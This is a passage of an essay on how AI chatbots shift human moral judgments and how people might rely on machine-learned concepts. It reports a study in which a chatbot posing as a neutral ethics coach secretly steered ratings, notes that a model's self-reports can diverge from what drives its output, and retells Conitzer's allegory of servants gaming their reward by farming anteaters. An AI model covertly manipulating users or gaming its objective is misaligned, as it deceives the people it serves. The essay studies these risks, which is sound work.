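Each chatbot raised the leaning that matched its own theory and left the other mostly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects for a couple of messages per dilemma. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the utilitarian change lasts better, because only the deontological score fell by a statistically significant amount between the last two sessions. But the deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16, which are too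 similar to give that conclusion much support.

Participants answered the same twenty dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their earlier answers about the runaway trolley or the crying baby without changing how they would judge a new case. Study 1 also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that the two chatbots made people's judgments diverge, but not how people would have judged the dilemmas without discussing them.

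### From dilemmas to policies

In Study 2, Lyu and colleagues added a control group, dividing 274 Americans among the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot and no chatbot. Compared with people who answered alone, users of the deontological chatbot had a stronger deontological leaning (d = 0.77) and a weaker utilitarian one (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot strengthened people's utilitarian leaning (d = 0.67) and had no clear effect on their deontological leaning.

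All participants then read eleven policy proposals on subjects including abortion, compulsory vaccination, gun ownership, torture and the death penalty. They rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The chatbots had not discussed any of these policies. The researchers found that the deontological chatbot made people lean more deontological, which lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all eleven. The estimated drop in agreement ranged from about half a point for a right to abortion to about a fifth of a point for enforced quarantine. The researchers found no such effects for the utilitarian chatbot.

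If this holds up, an AI could change people's politics by discussing moral dilemmas that never mention politics, but the evidence for the link to policy is weaker than the evidence about the dilemmas. The figures are indirect effects, which combine two estimates: how much the chatbot raised someone's deontological leaning, and how strongly that leaning went along with opposing the policy. The first estimate is sound because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots. The second is only a correlation. Religious participants, for instance, might be both more deontological and more opposed to abortion without one causing the other. An indirect effect also doesn't show that a group's average support fell, because the same chatbot might raise support in some other way.

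A stronger attachment to moral rules went with less support for abortion rights, torture, gun restrictions and military service, an odd mix that Lyu and colleagues had predicted. People who think in terms of rules worry more about doing harm than about allowing it, so voting for a change may feel riskier to them than leaving things as they are. The researchers described every policy as new, so the survey's wording may explain part of the result. The same leaning might have made people defend some of these policies if they had been described as existing laws that the government might repeal, but the researchers did not test this.

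### A neutral coach with a hidden target

The most directive chatbot was also the one that posed as neutral. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the wrongs, an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach" discussed the case, with secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, a similar chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

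When the coach tried to make people stricter, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Only 26 people contributed to this result because many participants had rated nothing below 5. When the coach tried to make people more lenient, the average among the 47 who returned for the follow-up fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of wrongs people had not discussed hardly changed during the session.

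These figures are hard to interpret because the coach always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and someone who gives an extreme rating once will tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at high and low ratings of the wrongs people had not discussed. Those ratings did not drift towards the middle over five minutes, so the immediate effect seems real. The high ones did fall over two weeks, which leaves the lasting leniency in more doubt. Five minutes of thinking about both sides of a case could also soften an extreme view without any steering. The conversations about pets do not rule this out, because they gave people no chance to think this way.

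Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people did not notice the manipulation. That may well be true, but people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them, so asking participants directly whether they noticed would have given better evidence.

The researchers told the coach which considerations to raise, through questions and comparisons, rather than telling it to argue that nepotism is worse than people think. To make someone stricter, it was to bring up irreversible consequences, the duties of a role, and how many people a wrong affects. To make someone more lenient, it was to bring up pressure from the situation, missing information, and whether the harm could be put right. An honest adviser might raise any of these considerations, but the coach chose between the two lists according to which way it was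 meant to move the person's judgment.

The changes in these last two experiments lasted for two weeks, while the shift that Rahman and colleagues found was gone by the next task. This difference may come from the follow-up questions rather than from whether the chatbot had an aim. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and asked about their values in general, while Lyu's and Teng's teams asked again about the same cases that people had discussed. Someone who decided two weeks ago that the manager's favouritism was serious can repeat that verdict from memory. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of chatbot with both kinds of follow-up.

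### Borrowed words

A concept introduced by an AI can outlast the conversation if people keep using the word for it, and there is some evidence that people pick up an AI's vocabulary. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's written advice with the messages from their own chatbot and with the messages the same chatbot sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The share of distinct words in the advice that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation than for the other person's. People rarely copied phrases. The longest run of shared words averaged about one and a half words, not counting common words such as "the".

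Chatbots also repeat what users type, so some of those words may have come from the participant. Evidence from speech, such as recorded lectures, avoids this problem because the speaker is not replying to a chatbot. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in spoken English after its release. This suggests that people can absorb a machine's word choices without deciding to. Saying "delve" instead of "look into" commits a speaker to very little, but a word that commits them to much more, such as "pruning", could spread in the same way.

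Borrowed words might then affect the chatbot's later answers. Suppose a committee member picks up "pruning" from a chatbot and later asks it, "When is pruning appropriate?" Her wording implies that switching off a copy is a kind of maintenance, and an agreeable chatbot will probably answer in those terms. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that the values a model expresses in everyday use partly mirror those of the person using it. If so, the chatbot's answer would repeat her new vocabulary and appear to agree with her. She might take this as a second opinion, although she got the word from the chatbot. None of these teams tracked people's vocabulary over a series of conversations, so the strength of any such loop is unknown.

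### Separating a concept from its arguments

In all of these experiments, the AI could supply concepts, facts and arguments together. The suggestion about the death penalty combined a classification, a reason and a conclusion in one sentence. The deontological chatbot gave people the idea of a duty and argued from it. Even the chatbots told not to recommend anything could point out consequences that a participant had missed. The concepts, facts or arguments could each have influenced people, and the results do not show how much of the change came from the concepts.

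*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to test the effect of framing alone. In it, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots, which were meant to give the same accurate facts and differ only in the values they appealed to. Before and after the discussion, participants rated how far they wanted to cut or increase spending on an eight-point scale. Support for spending rose by 0.18 points after the chatbot that favoured an increase, fell by 0.25 after the neutral one and fell by 0.44 after the one that favoured a cut. Only the chatbot that favoured an increase differed reliably from the neutral one in its effect.

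The chatbots' instructions undermine the claim about framing. Wise and colleagues told one chatbot to "persuasively convince" the user to decrease the budget and another to convince the user to increase it. They told both to draw on fiscal conservatism without naming it. The chatbots therefore appealed to much the same value but argued for opposite conclusions, whereas a test of framing would change the frame and leave the conclusion open. The study also lost 178 of its 514 recruits because of connection errors, too few messages or unfinished surveys.

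Wise and colleagues report that some people reacted against a chatbot whose values clashed with theirs. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favored cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending. But 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot did the same, so the difference of three people is weak evidence of such a reaction.

A better experiment could use the stored mind scans that an AI might call either "dormants" or "backups". Participants would advise a company on whether it may delete the scans of customers who have died. Each would talk to a chatbot that calls the scans "dormants", "backups" or "stored scans", with a third of participants assigned to each term. The chatbot would never recommend anything. For half of each group it would only answer factual questions, and for the other half it would also present one argument for deletion and one against,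 worded the same in every group except for the noun.

Changing only the term would take some care. A language model that reads the word "backups" will probably talk more about storage costs, so participants given different terms would also get different facts and arguments. Software between the participant and the model could prevent this. The model would only see and write "stored scans", and the software would replace that phrase with the assigned term on the participant's screen and change it back in the participant's replies. Participants could still ask different questions because of their assigned term, but that would be one of the effects under study, and the researchers could count the questions.

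The word "dormant" might itself give people information, since it suggests that the scan could wake up. To control for this, the experimenters could tell everyone plainly that the company can restart any scan at any time, and check that they had understood. Any remaining difference between the groups would then be hard to attribute to what people had learned from the words.

The final questions should avoid all the assigned terms and ask about "the file that the company holds". They should also cover a case that nobody discussed, such as a copy that the company has paused for a year. The researchers should ask the same questions again two weeks later. The answers would help show whether people had learned a way of sorting cases or only remembered a verdict. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 400 people in each. Six groups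 would therefore need about 2,400 people, slightly fewer than took part in the autocomplete experiments.

Swapping nouns tests the effect of a word's associations, but a concept also groups things. A companion experiment could test the effect of grouping by having the AI sort past cases under headings with no associations, such as "Group A" and "Group B". The AI would group stored scans with patients in comas for some participants and with medical records for others. All participants would read the same case descriptions.

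If people who read "dormants" protected the scans more even when they heard no arguments, the term itself would have changed their judgement. If the groups differed only when they heard the arguments, the term would matter mainly by making one argument seem to fit the case better. If the groups never differed, that would suggest that arguments and facts caused most of the effects in the earlier experiments, and that a committee could worry less about the terms its chatbot uses.

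## Teaching people concepts that machines have learned

In these experiments, chatbots raised considerations that people already had words for, such as duty and irreversible harm. A concept learned by a machine may have no word, in which case someone has to find it inside the system before anyone else can learn it. The most ambitious attempt to do this so far was in chess, which computers have played better than people for decades.

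AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts could still be decoded from its internal activity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

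### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position it is given, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for the position. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied, this list has 16,384 entries.

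They treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. A direction is another list of the same length, which gives each entry a weight. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find directions without deciding in advance what to look for, the researchers compared plans. They used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these probably involved something difficult that the program had learned late in its training. For each position, the search provides one line of play that AlphaZero rates best and others that it rates worse. The researchers looked for a direction v such that

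v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after move t of the best line, z⁻ₜ is the list after the same number of moves in a worse line, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding as above. Whatever v measures, the better plan has at least as much of it throughout. (If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) The researchers also favoured directions that put weight on few of the entries, so that each direction would capture one idea and little else.

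Most of the candidates were not useful. Some applied to only one position, and others were things that players already knew. The researchers first tested whether another system could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected example positions where the inequality held. They then took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training on examples of a useful concept should improve the earlier version's choices in positions it had not seen, and should do so faster than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

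The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and checked which set gave better building blocks for reconstructing each concept's direction. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games did better however many building blocks they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 survived both filters. A concept that passes this test is missing from human games but isn't necessarily new to humans. Players may know it well and avoid it because it is too risky for someone who can't calculate as far ahead as AlphaZero.

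### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the researchers thank in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each worked on three or four concepts, mostly different from the other players'. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines, and finally solved new puzzles that exemplified the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

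In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's plan was to move it further, tempt Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and only then retreat it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can later safely trade the queen, the most powerful piece, for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

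| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If nobody had learned anything, and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say firm conclusions would need a larger study.

 

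The grandmasters had no comparison group, which is a bigger problem than the sample size. When the learner was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the researchers did compare training on a concept with training on random positions. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players look for hidden ideas anyway. The scores could also understate what the players learned, because in the last phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

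The method doesn't produce definitions of concepts, so whatever the players learned, they learned without one. The researchers themselves described the bishop concept as using tactical weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but warned that this might not capture it. Their description would also fit many ordinary chess plans.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles, so they didn't have to put the machine's concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) address how to name such concepts in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines sort the world differently, so an ordinary word for a machine concept is likely to mislead. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the network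 had found the human concept of sentiment. A new name would remind people that the network's concept probably differs from the human one.

One objection is that people can describe new things with old words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description might work for any concept, but think it would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a definition every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". In a deliberation about values, though, a long description helps because people can dispute it clause by clause. The advantage of an invented word over a familiar one is that it suggests very little until someone explains it, whereas "dormant" reminds people of seeds and hibernation.

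Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add such words to a language model. A model stores a list of numbers for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. The researchers added a new word to Gemma, a small Google model, and gave it the numbers of an unrelated word as a starting point. They then trained the model on questions that ended by using the new word to request a kind of answer, paired with answers that had some property, such as being one sentence long. Training could change only the new word's numbers, so any new behaviour had to come from the word.

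To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers the word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. The word for one-sentence answers closed 98% of that gap, reducing the average to about two sentences. Across seven properties, including flattery and incorrectness, the average share of the gap closed was 92%.

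The researchers chose all seven properties themselves, and all are easy to state in English. Existing words seem to be enough for concepts like these. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a different model on a new word for short answers, which cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, while plain instructions cut it to 55. For answers suited to children, plain instructions did better than a new word.

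New words should be more useful for concepts that are hard to state. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to testing such a concept when they trained a word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead.

### Asking the model what a word means

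Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma to explain its new words. It said the word for incorrect answers meant "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had been trained only on examples. A model can easily make up a plausible explanation, so the researchers replaced the new word with the explanation and checked whether Gemma still behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. Longer explanations, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first one-word synonym Gemma gave closed only 25%.

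Gemma's suggested synonyms for the word that meant a one-sentence answer included "lack". Few people would take a request for "a lack answer" as a request to be brief, but it reduced Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. When the researchers asked Gemma for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, the instructions came down to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

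Plug-in evaluation shows only whether an explanation works on a model. "Lack" closes 65% of the gap by the formula above, far more than most of the synonyms, but it would teach a person almost nothing. The long explanation for incorrect answers closed 127% of the gap, partly through an instruction for Gemma to produce random words or strings of characters. Such answers are certainly wrong, but someone who read that explanation would get a strange idea of what an incorrect answer is. To test an explanation on people, researchers could ask them to classify new cases and compare their answers with the model's, much as the grandmasters had to find moves in new positions.

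A model can use a strange word for an ordinary concept. When Park and colleagues asked their model about the new word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes invented terms such as "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these terms were garbled versions of the new word.

### What a model can put into words

An explanation is useful only if it depends on the concept it is meant to explain. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which internal patterns a model can report. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that made the model more likely to use that word later, on average over a thousand texts. Together, these patterns make up what they call the J-space. Anthropic, the company behind the research, says in its summary, *A global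 workspace in language models* (2026), that only a few dozen concepts are active there at once and that they make up under 10% of the model's internal activity.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby", so its report depended on the J-space. In another, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers had to alter the model to get this result, but it shows that a model's report can differ from the information that guides its writing.

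This is partly reassuring for people who want to question an AI about its concepts. Anthropic reports that Claude's multi-step reasoning almost disappeared when the researchers removed the contents of the J-space, so a model can probably name the concepts it uses to reason step by step. But choosing "controlling" over "protective" in a case summary may be more like continuing a Spanish passage. If so, a social worker who asks the AI why it chose that word could get a sensible answer that has little to do with the real cause.

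The method can also miss concepts without names. It mainly finds patterns linked to single words, or parts of words, already in the model's vocabulary. A concept that no existing word fits might appear only as a mixture of other words, or not at all. The amount of activity outside the J-space is a poor guide to how many unnamed concepts a model has, because much of that activity handles routine matters such as grammar.

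### Winning as a check

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to tell whether a concept is useful there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A player who doubts AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre can try it in a hundred games and count the wins. The study instead counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and didn't measure whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. A plan that is best for AlphaZero may be a poor choice for a person who can't calculate what follows, but playing more games would settle that too.

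Suppose researchers repeated the experiment with moral cases about copied minds. A panel judges some cases, studies an AI's verdicts on them and then judges new cases, and its agreement with the AI rises from 25% to 47%. In chess, a rise like this is evidence of learning, because AlphaZero's victories show that its moves are usually good. In the moral version, it would show only that the panel had come closer to the AI's way of sorting cases, and the AI's concept of a person could be a real insight or an accident of its training. Lyu and colleagues' deontological and utilitarian chatbots each moved people towards its own theory. Where the theories conflict, at least one group must have moved away from the right answer, if there is one.

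A utilitarian might reply that moral concepts have measurable results too, because some ways of thinking leave people better off than others. Those results are often good evidence. But while the rules of chess already define winning, people judging moral concepts would first have to agree that well-being is the result that counts, and then decide whether two running copies of Ada count once or twice in the total.

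People can still check parts of a moral concept. If the AI's term implies that a paused copy feels nothing, researchers may be able to find evidence for or against that claim. People can also ask whether the AI applies the term consistently, and whether those the term describes think it fits their experience. These checks could expose a bad concept, but two concepts of a person could pass all of them and still lead to different answers about whether switching off one of Ada's copies kills someone. Playing another hundred games would not help the committee choose between them.

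## Relying on concepts one cannot unpack

A committee may reason with an AI's concept of a person even if it can't test that concept. The risk depends partly on how well the members understand the concept. Conceptual dependence, which comes in degrees, means reasoning with a concept when one can't explain or check how it applies without the AI that supplied it.

Suppose the AI advising the committee about Ada's copies coins the word "tavic" and argues as follows:

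- Switching off a running copy kills someone only if the copy is tavic.
- This copy is not tavic.
- Therefore, switching off this copy does not kill anyone.

The argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if both premises are. A member can see this without knowing what "tavic" means, since the argument would be just as valid with "purple" in its place. But to know whether to accept the conclusion, she has to judge the premises.

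### From defining a word to repeating it

Judging the premises is easiest if she can define the word. Suppose the AI explains that a copy is tavic if it has made a plan that no other copy shares. She can then check the second premise by asking the copy about its plans. She can test the first premise against other cases, such as a copy of a newborn baby's mind. That copy would have no plans, yet she may be sure that switching it off would kill someone. If so, she should reject the first premise.

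Now suppose she can't define "tavic" but has learned to apply it from fifty examples, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. She can still classify this copy herself and notice if the AI's answer seems wrong. But she can't say what tavic copies have in common, so she can't ask whether that feature should decide who lives, or explain the decision to Ada. Many ordinary concepts, such as cruelty, are also easier to recognise than to define, but most people have seen what cruelty does to its victims, so they know why it matters.

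Someone who can apply the word only by asking the AI has to take the second premise on trust. She could ask about hundreds of copies and look for a pattern in the answers, or ask the same question twice and compare the answers. But she can't spot a mistake about a single copy. If the company updated the AI and the new version applied the word to different copies, she might not notice that the word's meaning had changed.

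Finally, a person may only be able to repeat the word. Suppose the company has retired the AI, and a new member joins the committee and finds a rule that only tavic copies are people. He can correctly infer from the rule that if copy 7 is a person, it must be tavic, but he has no way to find out whether copy 7 is tavic or whether the rule was ever a good one.

### Words that other people understand better

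Some dependence of this kind is normal. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", and he thought this was possible because other speakers could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word "gold", for example, but most of them can leave it to others to test whether a ring is really gold.

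Tyler Burge argued that people can think with a concept even if they misunderstand it. In his best-known example, retold in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a man asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor says that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, and the man gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. He evidently thinks he was wrong about arthritis, rather than right about some private concept of his own. Burge then imagines a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for other rheumatic complaints as well. In that community, the same man, with the same body and history, would have a different thought when he used the word.

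In *Reference without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch argue that ordinary speakers do not share a word's meaning by deferring to experts. Many philosophers have concluded that they do, but Cappelen and Deutsch say that neither Putnam nor Burge claimed this. For example, people who trust a religious guru over their doctor about arthritis are still talking about arthritis. Cappelen and Deutsch distinguish wanting to refer to whatever the experts refer to from believing what the experts say. They think people need experts to learn about arthritis, but not to talk about it. If they are right, the committee's new member may be able to talk about tavic copies perfectly well, but that would not help him judge the rule.

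The example of gold also depends on there being a metal that the testers can be wrong about. If "tavic" simply means whatever the AI calls tavic, the AI can never misapply it, just as no visit to a family could show that the city's official "at risk" score was mistaken.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider two ways people could adopt a word, "gloobish", for a feature that an AI detects but they can't describe. People could define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but it gives them little that they couldn't already get by quoting the AI. Or they could rely on the AI to fix what the word means without making the AI part of the meaning, so that "gloobish" just stands for the feature. Cappelen and Dever prefer the second way because it would make the AI's concept part of human language,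 but they are unsure how to achieve it. Deference between people may involve respecting someone who knows more, and it isn't clear that an AI knows things in that sense.

If "tavic" works in the first way, the committee's first premise means that switching off a copy kills someone only if the copy has the feature that the AI refers to as "tavic". Few people would accept this without hearing what the feature was, but when the premise contains only the word "tavic", an appeal to the AI's authority can look like a moral principle.

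*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a chatbot's words mean nothing, because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention that language models cannot plausibly have. On this view, "tavic" would have no meaning until people gave it one. The committee could still sort copies by the AI's answers, just as people can act on a warning light without thinking that the light means anything by it.

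### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether relying on others is worse in moral matters than in factual ones, such as identifying elms or gold. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) surveys the debate. Most people would trust a friend about whether animals can suffer. It seems odder to stop eating meat because a friend says it is wrong, without hearing any reasons, even if the friend is usually right.

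Hills explains this through moral understanding, which she treats as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also conclude that the action is wrong from the facts that make it wrong, identify those facts when told that it is wrong, and do both in similar cases. These abilities help her judge correctly next time. In Hills's view, they also matter because a good person acts for the reasons that make an action right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth.

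By this standard, a committee member who has learned "tavic" from examples has some of the abilities, since she can reach verdicts about new copies but can't explain them. A member who has to ask the AI can do less. She can recite "it wasn't killing, because the copy wasn't tavic", which sounds like an explanation, but she can't reach a verdict about the next copy without the AI.

Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), raises a problem for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts. If some of these facts are hard to see, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. In the podcast interview *Are there moral experts?*, she accepts that moral deference can be fine in principle but thinks moral experts are especially hard to identify. People can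 check a weather forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but to check a moral adviser's record they would already need to know many of the right answers.

Hills thinks that doubts about reliability can't fully explain why people refuse moral testimony. Those doubts apply just as much to a person's own moral judgement, yet people who refuse moral testimony tend to feel that they ought to make up their own minds.

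Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks moral testimony poses no special problem that needs explaining. In one case that makes it look bad, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. She argues that this disturbs people because he doesn't already know the answer. In more typical cases, relying on a friend seems sensible. An engaged couple might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more wedding money from the richer set of parents, since their own interests could bias them. A woman who can't always tell whether her emails are rude might rely on a friend with a better ear. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, which takes practice that not everyone has had.

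The case closest to the committee's comes from the philosopher Karen Jones, whom Hills quotes. Peter opposes sexism but recognises only its most blatant forms. When women he knows call a man sexist, he often can't see why, even after they point to their evidence. Jones thinks he should take their word for it, and this seems right. But Peter knows what sexism is and why it is bad, and he relies on the women only to tell him whether this man is an example. A committee member who has to ask the AI about "tavic" relies on it to tell them whether something is tavic and also for the claim that being tavic matters. In Sliwa's cases, too, the couple know what fairness is, and the woman understands why she should avoid being rude.

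*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead attributes the suspicion to people's dislike of deferring to someone who is no better placed than they are to know the answer. If that is the whole problem, the committee should not object to deferring to an AI that knows more about moral questions. The committee would still need to find out whether the AI knows more, which is the difficulty McGrath raises.

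Relying on the AI could still be better than the alternatives. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies to Hills that showing something is less than ideal doesn't show that it is bad. Hills herself accepts that people with poor moral judgement should sometimes do as a wiser person tells them. If the AI were reliable on questions about killing, following it could save lives that would be lost if the committee relied on its own guesses. But the members would be unlikely to notice if the AI stopped being reliable.

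### Concepts that may not translate

The committee's problem would be temporary if someone could eventually explain "tavic" in ordinary words. That is more likely if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, which is the idea that very different minds studying the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. For example, the concept "tree" lets a person, and perhaps any other mind, predict a lot without tracking every leaf.

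John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into an AI's terms. If it is false, he writes, a faithful translation might be too long to fit inside the AI. Wentworth mostly expects the hypothesis to hold, but his own estimate is that there is about a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is basically right to reject it.

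Wentworth asks whether an AI could represent human concepts, because he wants to know whether it could follow human instructions. Translating an AI's concepts for people is more limited, because people can keep much less in mind at once. Suppose that whether a copy is tavic depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about it. If the rule is "at least two of the first three", anyone can learn it. If there is no such pattern, the only complete definition is a table that gives a verdict for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of facts. At ten seconds a row, reading it would take about a year of eight-hour days. The committee could look up any copy in the table, but nobody could judge the rule as a whole.

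In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised if an AI shared some concepts with people, such as "electron". He expects less overlap in concepts about actions, and least in concepts that depend on how the mind using them works, among which he includes human values. For example, people have the concept "easy to understand" because thinking takes them effort, and an AI with nothing like effort might not have it. Lucius Bushnaq replies that an AI trying to predict people would benefit from a clear concept of the values they are struggling to express. The two points are compatible, because an AI could use human moral concepts to predict what people will say and other concepts to plan its own actions.

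AlphaZero offers some evidence that AIs have a mixture of human and unfamiliar concepts, since its network contained many human chess concepts and some that seem to be missing from human games. But chess concepts describe what happens on the board, where even Yudkowsky might expect some agreement between AIs and humans, so AlphaZero provides little evidence about concepts like pain or regret.

Cappelen and Dever consider how strange an AI's concepts could be. In their mildest example, people give an AI medical, weather, crime and traffic data to find out why life expectancy is falling. The AI finds a cause that doesn't fit any existing category, such as disease or violence, and can only point to instances of it: some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high atmospheric pressure. At the other extreme, an AI might produce maps or sentences that don't describe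 things in any way people can follow.

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure from ours, which might have nothing like nouns and predicates, or nothing like true and false sentences. He wouldn't apply the term to the first example. He compares such concepts to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word. Something is grue if it is green and is observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and is not observed before then. The word is odd, but like "green" it divides things into those it applies to and those it doesn't. For a committee, though, concepts of this milder kind may be more dangerous than alien ones. Nobody would vote on a map they couldn't understand, but they might vote on an English sentence containing "tavic" because the word fits neatly into it, and Eklund grants that some words like "grue" may be too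 strange for people to learn in practice.

When no exact translation exists, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for the nearest human equivalent. "I am in pain" doesn't do quite the same thing as "ouch", but a listener who treats one as the other will usually get by. A rough equivalent might be good enough for planning a hospital's budget. It is less reassuring when "tavic" and its nearest English equivalent differ on whether they apply to the copy that the committee is about to switch off.

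### Ants with human servants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer looks at the same gap from the side of the more intelligent party. He imagines that ants have somehow arranged for humans to serve them and do what they want, according to the ants' own concepts. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI, and the ants for people. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by human servants, each under a different arrangement.

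In the first scenario, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do because they have never studied anything outside their tasks. In the second, the humans have more freedom and are rewarded for killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to ant colonies for the satisfaction of killing the anteaters. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm.

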